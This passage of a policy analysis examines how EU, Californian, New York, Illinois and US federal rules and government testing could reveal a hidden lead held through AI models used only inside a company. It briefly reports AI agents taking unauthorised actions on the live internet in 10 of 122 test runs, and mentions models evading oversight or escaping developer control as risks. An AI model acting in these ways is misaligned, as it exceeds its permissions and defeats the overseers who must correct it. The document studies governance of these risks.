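The Act still binds companies that do not sign the Code. Until a European technical standard exists, Article 53 requires them to demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses. *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a brief from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, predicts that the Code will serve as the benchmark for these companies as well. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in Europe, similarly infers from the first requests that the AI Office expects companies to have signed the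 Code or to comply with its three chapters in another way.

A company that hasn't signed the Code, such as Meta, must still document the techniques behind an existing model, because Annex XI covers them. But the annex has no counterpart to the Code's six-month plans or its question about advances in computational efficiency, so a non-signatory could meet every item in the annex and argue that it doesn't have to provide either. The questions most likely to expose a hidden lead are therefore in the Code, which companies can decline to sign.

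### What Lab A might write

Suppose Lab A decides to sell its model in Europe, and the AI Office asks for the Form. Lab A's secret is a way of choosing training data. A small model predicts which passages will teach the large model most at each stage, and the large model trains only on those. In the entry on the training process, Lab A might write:

> We trained the model in three stages. In pre-training, a transformer learned to predict the next token over 21 trillion tokens, using the AdamW optimiser. A smaller auxiliary model guided data selection throughout this stage. We then fine-tuned the model on written examples and trained it with reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

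Under "decision rationale", it might add:

> We chose model-guided data selection because it lowered validation loss at a fixed compute budget in our small-scale experiments.

Both entries are true. In them, Lab A names the technique, says when it used it and gives a reason. Lab A has a good case that it gave the general description the Form requires, because it included the sentence about the auxiliary model. Leaving that sentence out would have omitted a key design choice and probably broken the rules.

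An official probably couldn't tell that the technique is new. The official might look up the idea and find *DoReMi* (Xie et al., 2023), which used a small model to choose the mix of training data for a model about thirty times as large. The larger model reached the accuracy of an ordinary training run in 2.6 times fewer steps. Lab A's entry would therefore look like a routine use of published research. Lab A's advantage lies in how the small model scores passages and how often it revises the scores, which neither entry covers. Lab A might not know whether the technique is new either, since Lab B could have found the same thing and kept it secret.

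The official also could not infer a factor of four, because "lowered validation loss" would be true whether the technique cut the compute needed for a given loss by 2% or by 75%. Lab A could add that the technique cut this compute to a quarter, but no part of the Form requires a company to give that number.

The Model Report puts Lab A in a harder position. The technique plainly improves computational efficiency, by a factor of four, and a signatory acting in good faith would have reason to report it under Measure 7.5. But the relevant example mentions new architectures, while Lab A used an ordinary architecture with unusual data selection. Lab A would also have a weak argument that the technique made the model cheaper, not more dangerous. The argument is weak because a company that can train four times as efficiently can also build a stronger model with the chips it has, and signatories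 are supposed to interpret the Code in light of its purpose. Still, the Code leaves the first judgement about whether to report the technique to Lab A.

The numbers are harder to write vaguely. Suppose the AI Office also held Lab B's Form, and both companies' Model Reports gave the same score on the same broad test. An official could then calculate

efficiency ratio = Lab B's compute ÷ Lab A's compute = (2.0×10^26) ÷ (5.0×10^25) = 4.

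The Commission's guidelines allow a 30% error in each figure, so the true ratio could be anywhere from about 2.2 to 7.4. Even the low end of that range puts Lab A ahead in efficiency. Energy use provides a rough check on the compute figure. Lab A's 11,700 chips, drawing 700 watts each for 100 days, would use about 20,000 megawatt-hours, excluding cooling and other equipment. Much higher energy use would suggest that Lab A had done more training than it reported.

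The calculation also works when both companies spend 2×10^26 FLOP and Lab A has the better model. If Lab A scores 62% on MMLU-Pro and Lab B scores 50%, the relation between score and compute that Mertens and colleagues estimated again implies a factor of about four. Small errors in Lab A's score matter, because 59% would imply a factor of about three and 65% a factor of about six.

An official who found such a ratio would still not know its cause. Lab A might have distilled the model from a stronger one whose compute it did not have to count, which would make the lab look more efficient than it is. The companies also supply the figures themselves, so the open letter that Uuk describes urged the EU to build the capacity to verify figures on compute and evaluations. The Future Society and two other organisations sent the letter to EU leaders in November 2026.

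### Know-how that nobody has written down

Everything so far assumes that Lab A could describe its technique fully if it wanted to. Two studies from the sociology of science give reasons to doubt that.

In *The TEA Set*, the sociologist Harry Collins (1974) studied British laboratories that were trying to copy the TEA laser, a powerful gas laser that works at atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory had developed the laser and announced it in 1970. Published articles described the device, and the scientists trying to copy it were experts in the field. Collins interviewed them about where they had got their information and whether their lasers worked.

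None of them built a working laser from written sources alone. Those who succeeded had all been in personal contact with someone who had already built one. Advice from a go-between who knew the subject but had not built a laser was not enough. Even direct contact sometimes failed, and success usually took an extended period of visits, telephone calls or staff exchanges.

Some scientists held information back from competitors, but others left out details because they didn't know they mattered. Collins later described an electrical lead that had to be short for the laser to work. A builder could keep it short because of how the parts fit together, without knowing that its length mattered, and so would not think to mention it. Similarly, a team training models may copy a setting from one successful run to the next for years without finding out that its results depend on it.

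Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi asked the same question about nuclear weapons in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995). They interviewed designers at American weapons laboratories and examined how several countries had developed them. The designers had detailed computer models and decades of records, but they also relied on judgement to decide, for example, whether a small change to a tested design was safe to make or how far to trust a calculation. New designers acquired this judgement over years by working with experienced colleagues and comparing their predictions with the results of explosions. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if design and testing stopped for long enough, the skill could disappear, and a later generation would have to reinvent much of it even if it had the documents.

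They found support in the history of countries that already had information about a working bomb. The Soviet Union obtained a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs in 1945, but did not test a copy until 1949. This is weaker evidence than the laser study, because producing the plutonium took much of that time. In the 1960s, the Livermore laboratory asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public information. They produced a credible design on paper, which also suggests that written knowledge can provide much of what a designer needs, though they did not have to build the bomb.

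Two companies could submit the same truthful entry and differ greatly in what they can do. Both might write that an auxiliary model guided their data selection, but one might get almost nothing from the method because its engineers had not learned to make it work at scale. An official who compared the entries would wrongly judge the companies to be equally capable. Documentation can also outlast a company's ability to use the method it describes. Under the Code, a company keeps old versions of its documentation until ten years after the model reaches the market, by which time everyone who made the method work may have left.

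AI training probably depends less on tacit know-how than laser building does, because much of the work is software, and code records exactly what a computer did. With Lab A's code, data and chips, another team could probably repeat the run. The team would need more judgement to make the technique work in a run ten times as large. In either case, the code would convey much more than 400 words could, but the Form does not require a company to hand it over.

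### Recognising a lead without reproducing it

However, a regulator only needs to know that Lab A has something Lab B lacks, while the scientists in Collins's study needed to build a laser. People who could not have built the TEA laser could still see whether one worked, because a working one made concrete smoke. A nuclear test is likewise evidence of a bomb to foreign governments that have never seen the design.

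The reply largely succeeds for capability. If Lab A's model does better on a fair test, officials don't need to understand why. The efficiency ratio extends the reply to methods, because any skill that helps Lab A get more from its compute will raise the ratio, even if nobody at the company can put the skill into words.

It is less convincing about the future. An official who has recognised one good model still has to judge whether Lab A can produce another with ten times the compute, and whether its advantage would last if three engineers left. Those judgements require some understanding of the method. Collins's later work suggests that an official could learn to discuss the method well without practising it, but only through long contact with people who do. After decades of talking to gravitational-wave physicists, Collins, a sociologist, answered a set of technical questions alongside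 one of them, and most of the nine physicists who judged the answers could not tell which were Collins's.

The AI Office would need staff with that kind of experience to notice when an ordinary-looking sentence about data selection needed a follow-up question. In July 2025 the experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter warned that nobody at the AI Office had the job of following the frontier of AI development. According to the Future of Life Institute, they recommended a dedicated foresight unit and 100 staff for the AI safety unit, and urged the Commission to recruit from the leading companies, as Britain had done. The AI Office has since appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing, according to Mätzler. In November 2026 it also presented the Act's advisory forum with a review of technological developments that covered the automation of AI research.

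## Reporting on models used only inside the company

The EU's documentation duties start when a company places a model on the market. If Lab A uses its model only in-house, whether European officials hear about it depends on how the courts interpret a few definitions. California's SB 53, and the New York and Illinois laws that closely follow it, explicitly require companies to report on internal use, but only on its catastrophic risks.

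### When the AI Act reaches a model nobody sells

The AI Act distinguishes between a model and a system, which is a model together with the software around it, such as an interface, tools and permission to read or change files. A company places either on the market when it first supplies it for distribution or use on the EU market as part of a commercial activity, even for free. A company puts a system into service when it supplies the system for first use, either to a customer or "for own use in the Union". Article 2(1)(a), which sets the Act's scope, covers placing systems on the market and putting them into service, but for models it mentions only placing them on the market.

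The duties that could expose a hidden lead, such as the notice to the Commission and the technical documentation, apply to models. So it is not enough for officials to show that Lab A uses an AI system at its offices in Europe. Pistillo finds the most persuasive bridge from the system to the model in Recital 97. Applied to Lab A, the argument for coverage has four steps:

1. Lab A's staff work with the model through a system that can read code and start training runs, because a bare model could do little for them.
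2. Lab A supplies this system to its own staff, some of whom work in the EU, and so puts it into service.
3. Under Recital 97, when a company builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model counts as placed on the market.
4. Lab A therefore owes the Act's duties for models.

Lab A's lawyers could answer as follows:

1. Article 2(1)(a) brings a model within the Act only when its developer places it on the market.
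2. Nobody outside Lab A can obtain the model, so in the ordinary sense of the words Lab A has placed nothing on any market.
3. A recital can shed light on an article but cannot override it.
4. Recital 97 itself lifts the duties when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes, provided these are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights.
5. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research and development before they reach the market, and this one will never reach it.

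Recital 97 contains both the rule that brings Lab A's model under the Act and an exception that removes it. The exception directly follows the rule, which suggests that the drafters meant it as a limit, yet Pistillo mentions it only in a footnote. However, in the text reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, the next sentence provides that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties because of the harm they could do. That sentence supports the Commission's view that companies cannot use the exception for their most capable models.

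Lab A could also argue that if its model is not a general-purpose model until it reaches the market, it cannot be a general-purpose model with systemic risk before then either. Pistillo points out that the Act would then apply to an internal tool built on a weak, specialised model, but not to one built on the company's most powerful general model. Covering models used only internally fits the Act's purpose better, and the Commission, which enforces these duties, leans towards that reading. But excluding them is closer to the wording of the articles, and a company would have a fair chance of winning on that basis in court.

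OpenAI informed the AI Office after the Hugging Face break-in, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. This is weak evidence that companies think the Act covers models used only internally, because a company can report something without accepting that it had to, and OpenAI also sells models in Europe to which the Act plainly applies.

### The research exemption

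Even if the Court of Justice decided that the Act covers internal models, Lab A could still claim the research exemption in Article 2(6). A model built for general use and later assigned to research would probably not qualify, because the exemption covers only models developed specifically for research. Recital 25 also contrasts scientific research with "product-oriented" research, which the Act covers once a company puts the resulting system to use.

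The Act defines neither scientific nor product-oriented research. Pistillo looks to REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, which draws a similar distinction. Under REACH, scientific research takes place in controlled conditions and involves less than one tonne of a substance a year, while product-oriented research includes scaling up a production process in a pilot plant. By analogy, scientific research on AI would include deliberately training a small model with a hidden flaw to study that flaw. Work on using chips more efficiently or improving the training process would be product-oriented. Lab A's model is being used to find better ways to train the next model, so it would not qualify for the exemption under this test.

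The analogy with chemicals has limits, as Pistillo acknowledges. Some research is clearly scientific and also enormous, such as the work at CERN's Large Hadron Collider. Under the EU's data protection law, scientific research is a broad category that includes technological development and privately funded work. If Lab A's model discovered a new way for machines to learn, the discovery could be a scientific result and become the basis of a product a year later.

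Article 2(8) separately exempts research, testing and development before a company puts a system into service. This exemption covers Lab A's training and testing of its model, but not the use that follows. If a model moves gradually from experiments into daily work, it may be hard to say when that use began.

A company could also avoid the Act by keeping the model out of the EU. Lab A could give access only to its researchers in California, so that there was no "own use in the Union". Article 2(1)(c) also covers systems abroad if someone in the EU uses their output, so Lab A would have to keep any code or research results the model produces away from its staff in the EU. This would be inconvenient only for a company with a large research office there.

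Even if the AI Office wins the argument over scope, it might not get much detail. Kwon and Casper expect officials to receive mainly the company's safety framework for a model that stays in-house, because the Model Report is due when a model is placed on the market. If Recital 97 makes an in-house model count as placed on the market, the AI Office could argue that the Model Report is due as well.

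### What SB 53 requires

California's SB 53 avoids most of these puzzles because it explicitly covers internal use. A large frontier developer must publish a safety framework, send the state confidential summaries about internal use, and publish a transparency report when it releases a model.

The framework must cover ten topics on how the company deals with catastrophic risk, and three of them concern models that outsiders may never see. The company must explain how it assesses and manages risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around its oversight. It must explain how it reviews its assessments and safeguards before it releases a model or decides to "use it extensively internally". It must also explain how it protects the parameters of unreleased models against tampering and theft. The company must review the framework at least once a year, and if it makes a material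 change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

The law prescribes no particular tests or standards for the framework, but a company must keep the commitments it writes down (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025, *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*). Readers learn about the company's procedures but not its models, so Lab A could publish an excellent framework without revealing that it had a model to which the procedures applied.

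The internal-use summary is the document most likely to cover a model used only inside the company. The company must send California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its frontier models every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it gives the office in writing. It submits the summary through the same secure online portal it uses to report critical safety incidents, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. Only staff with a specific need to know may read the summary. The law requires the office to review incident reports but not the summaries.

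SB 53 also doesn't specify what an internal-use summary must contain, though it lists four items for an incident report and seven for a basic transparency report. Lab A could discuss the risks of "our frontier models" as a group without stating how many it has, when it finished them or what its staff do with them. Charnock and colleagues have proposed a list of items that companies could use for confidential reports like these, sorted into capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance. SB 53 allows companies to follow that list but doesn't require it.

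A company must publish the transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. Deploying a model means making it available to a third party to use, copy, modify or combine with other software. The company doesn't need to publish a report if it shares the model mainly so that someone else can evaluate it or help develop it. But if Lab A offered the model to only a dozen chosen customers, that would still count as deployment and require a report.

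In the report, every frontier developer gives its website, a way to contact it, and the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and general restrictions. Large frontier developers also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments and results, and describe how far outside evaluators were involved. Developers don't have to explain how they trained the model or say when their own staff started using it.

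Lab A's original model used too little compute for SB 53 to apply. Suppose the company instead uses 2×10^26 operations to train a model and earns enough revenue to count as a large frontier developer. It finishes the model in January, uses it in-house for nine months and starts selling it in October. On the default schedule, its summaries would reach Cal OES in about April, July and October. If the April summary mentioned the model, Cal OES would know about it six months before the public. The October transparency report would give the release date but not the completion date, so the public still could not tell how long Lab A had the model before releasing it.

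### New York and Illinois

Of the three states, only California has its law in force before 2027. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and large frontier developers will then send their summaries to a new office within the state's Department of Financial Services, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Lawmakers amended the act to bring it closer to SB 53. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the two states now require identical frameworks and transparency reports and define catastrophic risk the same way.

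New York's RAISE Act and California's SB 53 differ in two ways that matter for internal models. First, the Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* notes that New York's law applies only to models that a company develops or operates at least partly in New York, a limit that SB 53 lacks. Lab A could avoid New York's law by training and using its model entirely in other states, although the law would probably apply if a few engineers used the model from a Manhattan office. Second, California lets the company specify its own alternative to the three-month schedule. New York's wording, reproduced in IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, refers to a schedule that someone has "requested", which implies that a company cannot simply announce one.

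Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* reports that Governor J.B. Pritzker signed Illinois's law on 6 July 2026. The law also calls for a summary every three months, unless the state agrees to a different schedule. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* puts the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security in charge. Unlike the other two states, Illinois requires outside audits.

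Companies must make disclosures to Illinois from January 2027, but the state's requirements for a framework and an audit begin in January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). For a year, Illinois could receive summaries of risk assessments without itself requiring the framework that leads companies to do those assessments. This will make little difference to companies that already have a framework for California.

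### What a summary can leave out

SB 53 requires a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. Read literally, this requires nothing from a company that makes no assessment. Other parts of the law close most of this gap. Lab A must describe in its framework how it assesses the risks of internal use, and a statement that it never assesses them would be very unlikely to meet this duty. Lab A must also follow the framework, and the state can seek a penalty if it doesn't.

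The law sets no minimum number of assessments. Lab A could commit to assessing each model once, before wide internal use, and again only after a change it considers substantial. If it assessed the model in January and made no such change, it would have one assessment to summarise in April and perhaps nothing new in July. A more careful rival that tested its models every month would have much more to report. Because the framework is public, critics could at least see Lab A's thin schedule and press the company to improve it.

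Another problem is that SB 53 doesn't define "extensively." Kwon and Casper ask whether it refers to how long a company uses a model, how much it uses the model, or how heavily it relies on the results. Suppose twelve researchers at Lab A use the new model to design training runs, and the model takes up a third of the company's computing power. Lab A could decide that this use is not extensive because so few employees are involved. It could then postpone its review until it gives the model to all its engineers, even though most of the lead might come from those twelve researchers.

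This gap is narrower than Kwon and Casper suggest. They treat extensive use as the trigger for the law's obligations, but the statute uses the word "extensive" only once, in the requirement to describe the review before a model's release or extensive internal use. The duty to send summaries and the requirement to describe how the company manages internal risks both refer simply to "internal use". Lab A would therefore have to summarise any assessment it made of the twelve researchers' work. But if Lab A makes its assessments only as part of the review, postponing the review would also postpone the summary.

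SB 53's focus on catastrophic risk is a bigger obstacle to learning about a company's lead. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or escaping the control of its developer or user. A fall in share value is not property damage under the law, so a $100 billion drop in Lab B's market value would not count if Lab A caused it by using its model to overtake Lab B.

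Leading companies' safety policies already include thresholds for models that accelerate AI research, partly because people might lose control of models that improve very fast. Pistillo collected examples from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. One of Google DeepMind's thresholds is reached when a model could fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI capabilities, at a comparable cost. SB 53 doesn't require such a threshold, but a large frontier developer that puts one in its framework must then follow it. If the company treats fast research as a route to loss of control, its assessment belongs in the summary.

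This would reveal an extreme lead more readily than a smaller but useful one. Suppose Lab A's model makes its research one and a half times as fast. That is far short of replacing whole teams, so Lab A could truthfully report that the model remained below the threshold while still pulling steadily ahead of Lab B. The reply also does not cover commercial strategy. If Lab A used its model to choose which markets to enter or how much to bid for chips, it would have no reason to mention this in an assessment of catastrophic risk. Although the Legislature declared a need to "track the frontier of artificial intelligence research", the duties it wrote concern dangers.

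### Kwon and Casper's three gaps

Kwon and Casper compared four sets of rules as they stood in January 2026: the EU's AI Act with its Code of Practice, SB 53, RAISE, and the proposed federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. They found three gaps that could let an internal model avoid oversight, all present to some degree in every set of rules. First, it is unclear whether the rules cover internal use. Second, companies assess a model at fixed points, although the model keeps changing. Third, regulators know only what companies tell them.

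| Rules | Do they cover internal use? | Do they keep up with changes? | What can officials learn? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code | Probably, once the company builds the model into a system it uses; narrow research exemption | New assessment after a material change, but the company judges what is material | Safety framework and serious incidents; detailed report only on market placement |
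| California's SB 53 | Yes, but "extensively" is undefined and there is no register of developers | Summaries every three months; the company decides which changes need new disclosures | Summaries without test data; incidents within 15 days; protected whistleblowers |
| New York's RAISE Act | Yes, with the same undefined term, but only with a link to New York | As in California | Summaries without test data; incidents within 72 hours; a register of developers but not of models |
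| Proposed federal act | Developers must cooperate, but the state can enforce this only when they release a model | Annual updates to Congress; assessment before release | Code, data and parameters on request, if officials know whom to ask |

The federal bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025 would entitle officials to the most information, though they would have the least chance of using it. Lab A would have to give the Department of Energy its code, training data and model parameters on request, which would reveal far more about its technique than any summary. But the bill's main sanction is a ban on deploying a model without complying, and the bill defines deployment as giving access to someone outside the company. Kwon and Casper conclude that a company could run a powerful internal model for years while breaching its duty to cooperate, and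 that officials might find out only from a whistleblower or when the model was eventually released.

Companies release products in versions, partly because customers want consistent behaviour. Inside a company, engineers can retrain a model daily on the company's own code, connect it to new tools and split it into several specialised copies. Suppose Lab A makes fifteen small changes in a quarter, each of which cuts the time the model needs for a research task by 5%. Lab A could reasonably call each change minor, but together they cut the time by more than half. The Code of Practice handles this somewhat better than the state laws because it lists events that can trigger a new assessment, such as access to additional tools or more compute at run time, though the company still judges whether they matter.

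New York uses a register to reduce the imbalance of information. Large frontier developers must join it before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. California instead protects employees who report serious dangers, if their job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. That protection could do more to reveal a hidden lead than a register of company names, because an employee knows which models the company is running. But it covers only reports of danger or lawbreaking, so it would not protect an engineer who told the state merely that Lab A was a year ahead of everyone else.

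Kwon and Casper suggest that laws could instead apply according to what a model does, for example if it performs important work that the company relies on or has access to sensitive infrastructure. This test would cover the twelve researchers' model at Lab A, whatever the company called their work, but regulators would find it hard to check. Kwon and Casper also consider a limit on the total compute a company uses to run a model internally. Total compute is easier to verify but may have little to do with risk.

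### How long companies keep models to themselves

All these rules matter more the longer a company uses a model before releasing it. There is little public evidence on how long this period usually lasts. The clearest figure Pistillo gives comes from OpenAI, which reported that GPT-4 was available inside the company for six months before its release in 2023. That is one model from an early stage of the industry, so it doesn't show what is usual now.

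Other sources offer informed opinion. In *Managing risks from internal AI systems* (2025), Ashwin Acharya and Oscar Delaney wrote that the best AI systems at any given time are often internal and may be significantly better than public ones. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues argued similarly in *AI Behind Closed Doors*. Pistillo describes the idea as a common intuition among AI researchers, which fairly describes how strong it is. Some internal models may also never be released. Anthropic had no plan to release its "Model 2" when it disclosed the model in August 2026.

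Competition probably shortens the delay before release for most models, since a company with rivals close behind loses customers by waiting. A company far ahead can wait longer without losing them. If so, delays will be longest when a hidden lead is largest, and an average from ordinary releases would understate these delays.

Lab B might need four to fifteen months to catch up, so even a six-month delay before Lab A published a transparency report could use up anywhere from two fifths of Lab A's lead to all of it. Summaries every three months are a real improvement.

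### Summaries filed so far and developers abroad

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, so a company on the default schedule should have sent several summaries by December, but almost nothing about them is public. Cal OES explains on its website how to file a summary, but does not say how many it has received or from which companies. The law exempts the summaries from California's public records act. From 2027, Cal OES must publish an anonymised annual report on critical safety incidents, but the report need not cover internal-use summaries, so even the number of filings may stay unknown.

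Other governments may not learn much either. Kwon and Casper write that California can pass reports on to the federal government and other state agencies, but the provision they cite covers incident reports and reports from employees, not the internal-use summaries. SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal body, and its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government. If Lab A used its model internally on a classified federal contract, California might have no right to be told.

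Some developers abroad fall outside these laws. In October 2025, Singer and Phillips-Robins noted that the latest models from the Chinese company DeepSeek were below SB 53's compute threshold. SB 53 contains no territorial limit, so it may cover foreign companies above the threshold, but only California's attorney general can enforce it, through a civil lawsuit. A judgment would have little effect on a company with no staff, customers or property in the United States. New York's law would not apply to a model that its developer trained and used only in China. The AI Act would not apply either, as long as nobody in the EU used the model or its output.

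An American company with the same model would have to send California at least a brief summary of any risk assessment it made. A government that relied on these reports to judge which companies were ahead would therefore have some information about domestic companies and none about their foreign rivals.

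## Government testing before release

A government that tests a model itself does not have to rely on the company's description of what the model can do. Testers give the model tasks, such as finding a flaw in software, and score the results. In Britain and the United States, companies mostly provide models for these tests voluntarily, so what a government learns about a hidden lead depends on which models they provide and when.

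### What the British and American institutes receive

Britain set up AISI in 2023, and leading companies have voluntarily let it test models before release. Its American counterpart, CAISI, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. CAISI recently became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but most sources here use the older name.

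CAISI's early agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave it access to each company's major new models before and after release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In May 2026 it also announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of highly advanced models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. A few American officials have therefore tested the kind of model that can make up a hidden lead.

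Companies frequently give CAISI versions of their models with reduced safeguards or none. The version a customer buys may refuse to help with a cyberattack, so a tester with only that version might never find out how well the model can hack. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, where testers can use questions they couldn't safely send to a company's servers. Staff from other agencies may take part.

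NIST lists a clear view of international AI competition among the purposes of the agreements. The agreements therefore serve a direct interest in who is ahead, at least among countries. The disclosure duties in the European and state laws have no equivalent purpose.

### What the institutes have published

The early American agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests, but the two institutes published some joint results. *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* (2024) compared o1 with earlier models from OpenAI and Anthropic. On 40 public hacking challenges, o1 solved 45% and the best earlier model solved 35%. The institutes warned that their findings were preliminary because they had limited time and resources. The results showed roughly how o1 compared with other models at hacking, but not how OpenAI had trained it.

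CAISI later published evaluations of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In June 2026 Senator Ted Budd responded to reports that CAISI had been ordered to stop publishing. His office's *CAISI Letter* (2026) praised the evaluations for showing the public how Chinese and American models compared. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing the Wall Street Journal, linked the order to growing concern that people could misuse advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons.

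CAISI was still not publishing in November, according to an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). It also had no permanent director, and its $10 million annual budget was about one eighth of AISI's. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently begun informally supervising CAISI's staff.

AISI has continued to publish, disclosing in August 2026 that agents running on Anthropic and OpenAI models had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026). The disclosure is useful to people concerned about how the models behave, but it gives little indication of which company leads.

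### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Most of the order is about defending computer networks, but Section 3 covers unreleased models. It gave officials 60 days to create a secret test and a voluntary arrangement through which companies could submit models.

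The test is a "classified benchmarking process" for advanced cyber capabilities, led by the Treasury, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the National Security Agency (NSA), the main American agency for signals intelligence. The three also set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides whether a model meets the threshold, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA.

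The order defines this category by what a model can do and doesn't mention training compute. Lab A's efficient technique could keep its model below the European and Californian thresholds, but it wouldn't keep the model out of this category. However, the benchmark covers only hacking, so the NSA would have no reason to designate Lab A's model if it were brilliant at designing training runs but ordinary at breaking into computers. A large general lead would probably still show up on the benchmark, since models that are good at programming tend to be good at finding flaws in programs.

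A developer can ask the government whether the voluntary framework covers a model still under development. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the model's planned release to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government choose these partners together, aiming to protect critical infrastructure such as banks and hospitals.

Under the order, the 30-day period is measured back from the release to partners, which may come well before the public release. News reports often shorten this to "30 days before release". Suppose Lab A planned to give its model to ten banks on 1 June and to the public on 1 August. Government access would begin on 2 May at the earliest, three months before the public could use the model. Thirty days is a maximum, so Lab A could offer only three days of access before the release to the banks.

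If Lab A never plans to release the model, there is no release date from which to count back the 30 days. The company could still ask whether the model is covered and offer access on its own terms, but the order does not require either.

Section 3 ends with a clause that bars officials from treating the section as authority for a compulsory licence, preclearance or permit for new models. The clause does not limit their other powers. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) cites Bloomberg's reporting that earlier in 2026 the government blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national.

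The NSA may also have more influence than the order suggests. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported in December that the agency examined unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and occasionally slowed them. VandeHei compared the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime and wrote that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models", but named neither the models nor a source for that claim. If the article is right, some officials know much more about unreleased models than any public document shows, and companies may find the government's requests hard to refuse.

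### The unpublished framework

The White House announced on 3 August that the framework was complete. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Officials reviewed the framework with companies the next day but had no plans to publish it. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) cited three people familiar with the discussions, who said that only participating companies would receive the details. CBS News (2026) reported that it was still unpublished on 10 September.

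There are good reasons to keep the threshold secret. If it were published, hostile governments could learn which hacking skills worry American officials most, and a company could tune its model to score just below it. These reasons apply much less to procedural matters, such as how the government protects a company's secrets or who can become a trusted partner. The order classifies the benchmark and the threshold but not the framework. Even allied governments may not know whether they could qualify as partners.

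The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside the agency can catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, check the assessments, and that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners. These centres have secure buildings and technical staff, and they don't depend on money from AI developers. This extra check would take time, however, and the government may have only 30 days.

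The White House excluded open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, from the testing programme. The exclusion does little to conceal a lead after a model is published, because any government can download and test it. But a developer that planned to publish its best model would also have no place in the programme during the months before release, when only its own staff could use the model.

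### The NSA's request for access

At the end of August, the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference that the agency wanted "access to all the models". Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) points out that this could mean using a model through the company's service, running a copy inside a government network, or receiving one for security tests. Kosiba didn't say whether any developer had supplied an unreleased model, and his remarks don't show that the voluntary programme was fully running.

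The NSA would learn different things about Lab A from each kind of access. Through Lab A's own service, the agency would see only the model's answers, and Lab A would control which version produced them. With a copy on its own machines, the agency could test the same version repeatedly, measure how much computing power each answer used, and see the model's size and architecture. But it would still not have the training data or know how Lab A had selected it.

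The NSA also wants to use these models in its own work. A presidential directive of June 2026 required intelligence and defence agencies to make the most advanced models available to their staff without delay. An agency may learn more about a model from daily use than from a month of formal tests, because analysts will try it on problems that no test designer thought of. But an agency that depends on a company's models may be reluctant to offend the company by asking about models it has withheld.

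In May 2026, Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* cited a Washington Post report that the spy agencies and the Commerce Department disagreed about who should run the tests. The order gave the main role to the NSA and made the Commerce Department, which includes NIST, one of several bodies to consult.

### American testers before British ones

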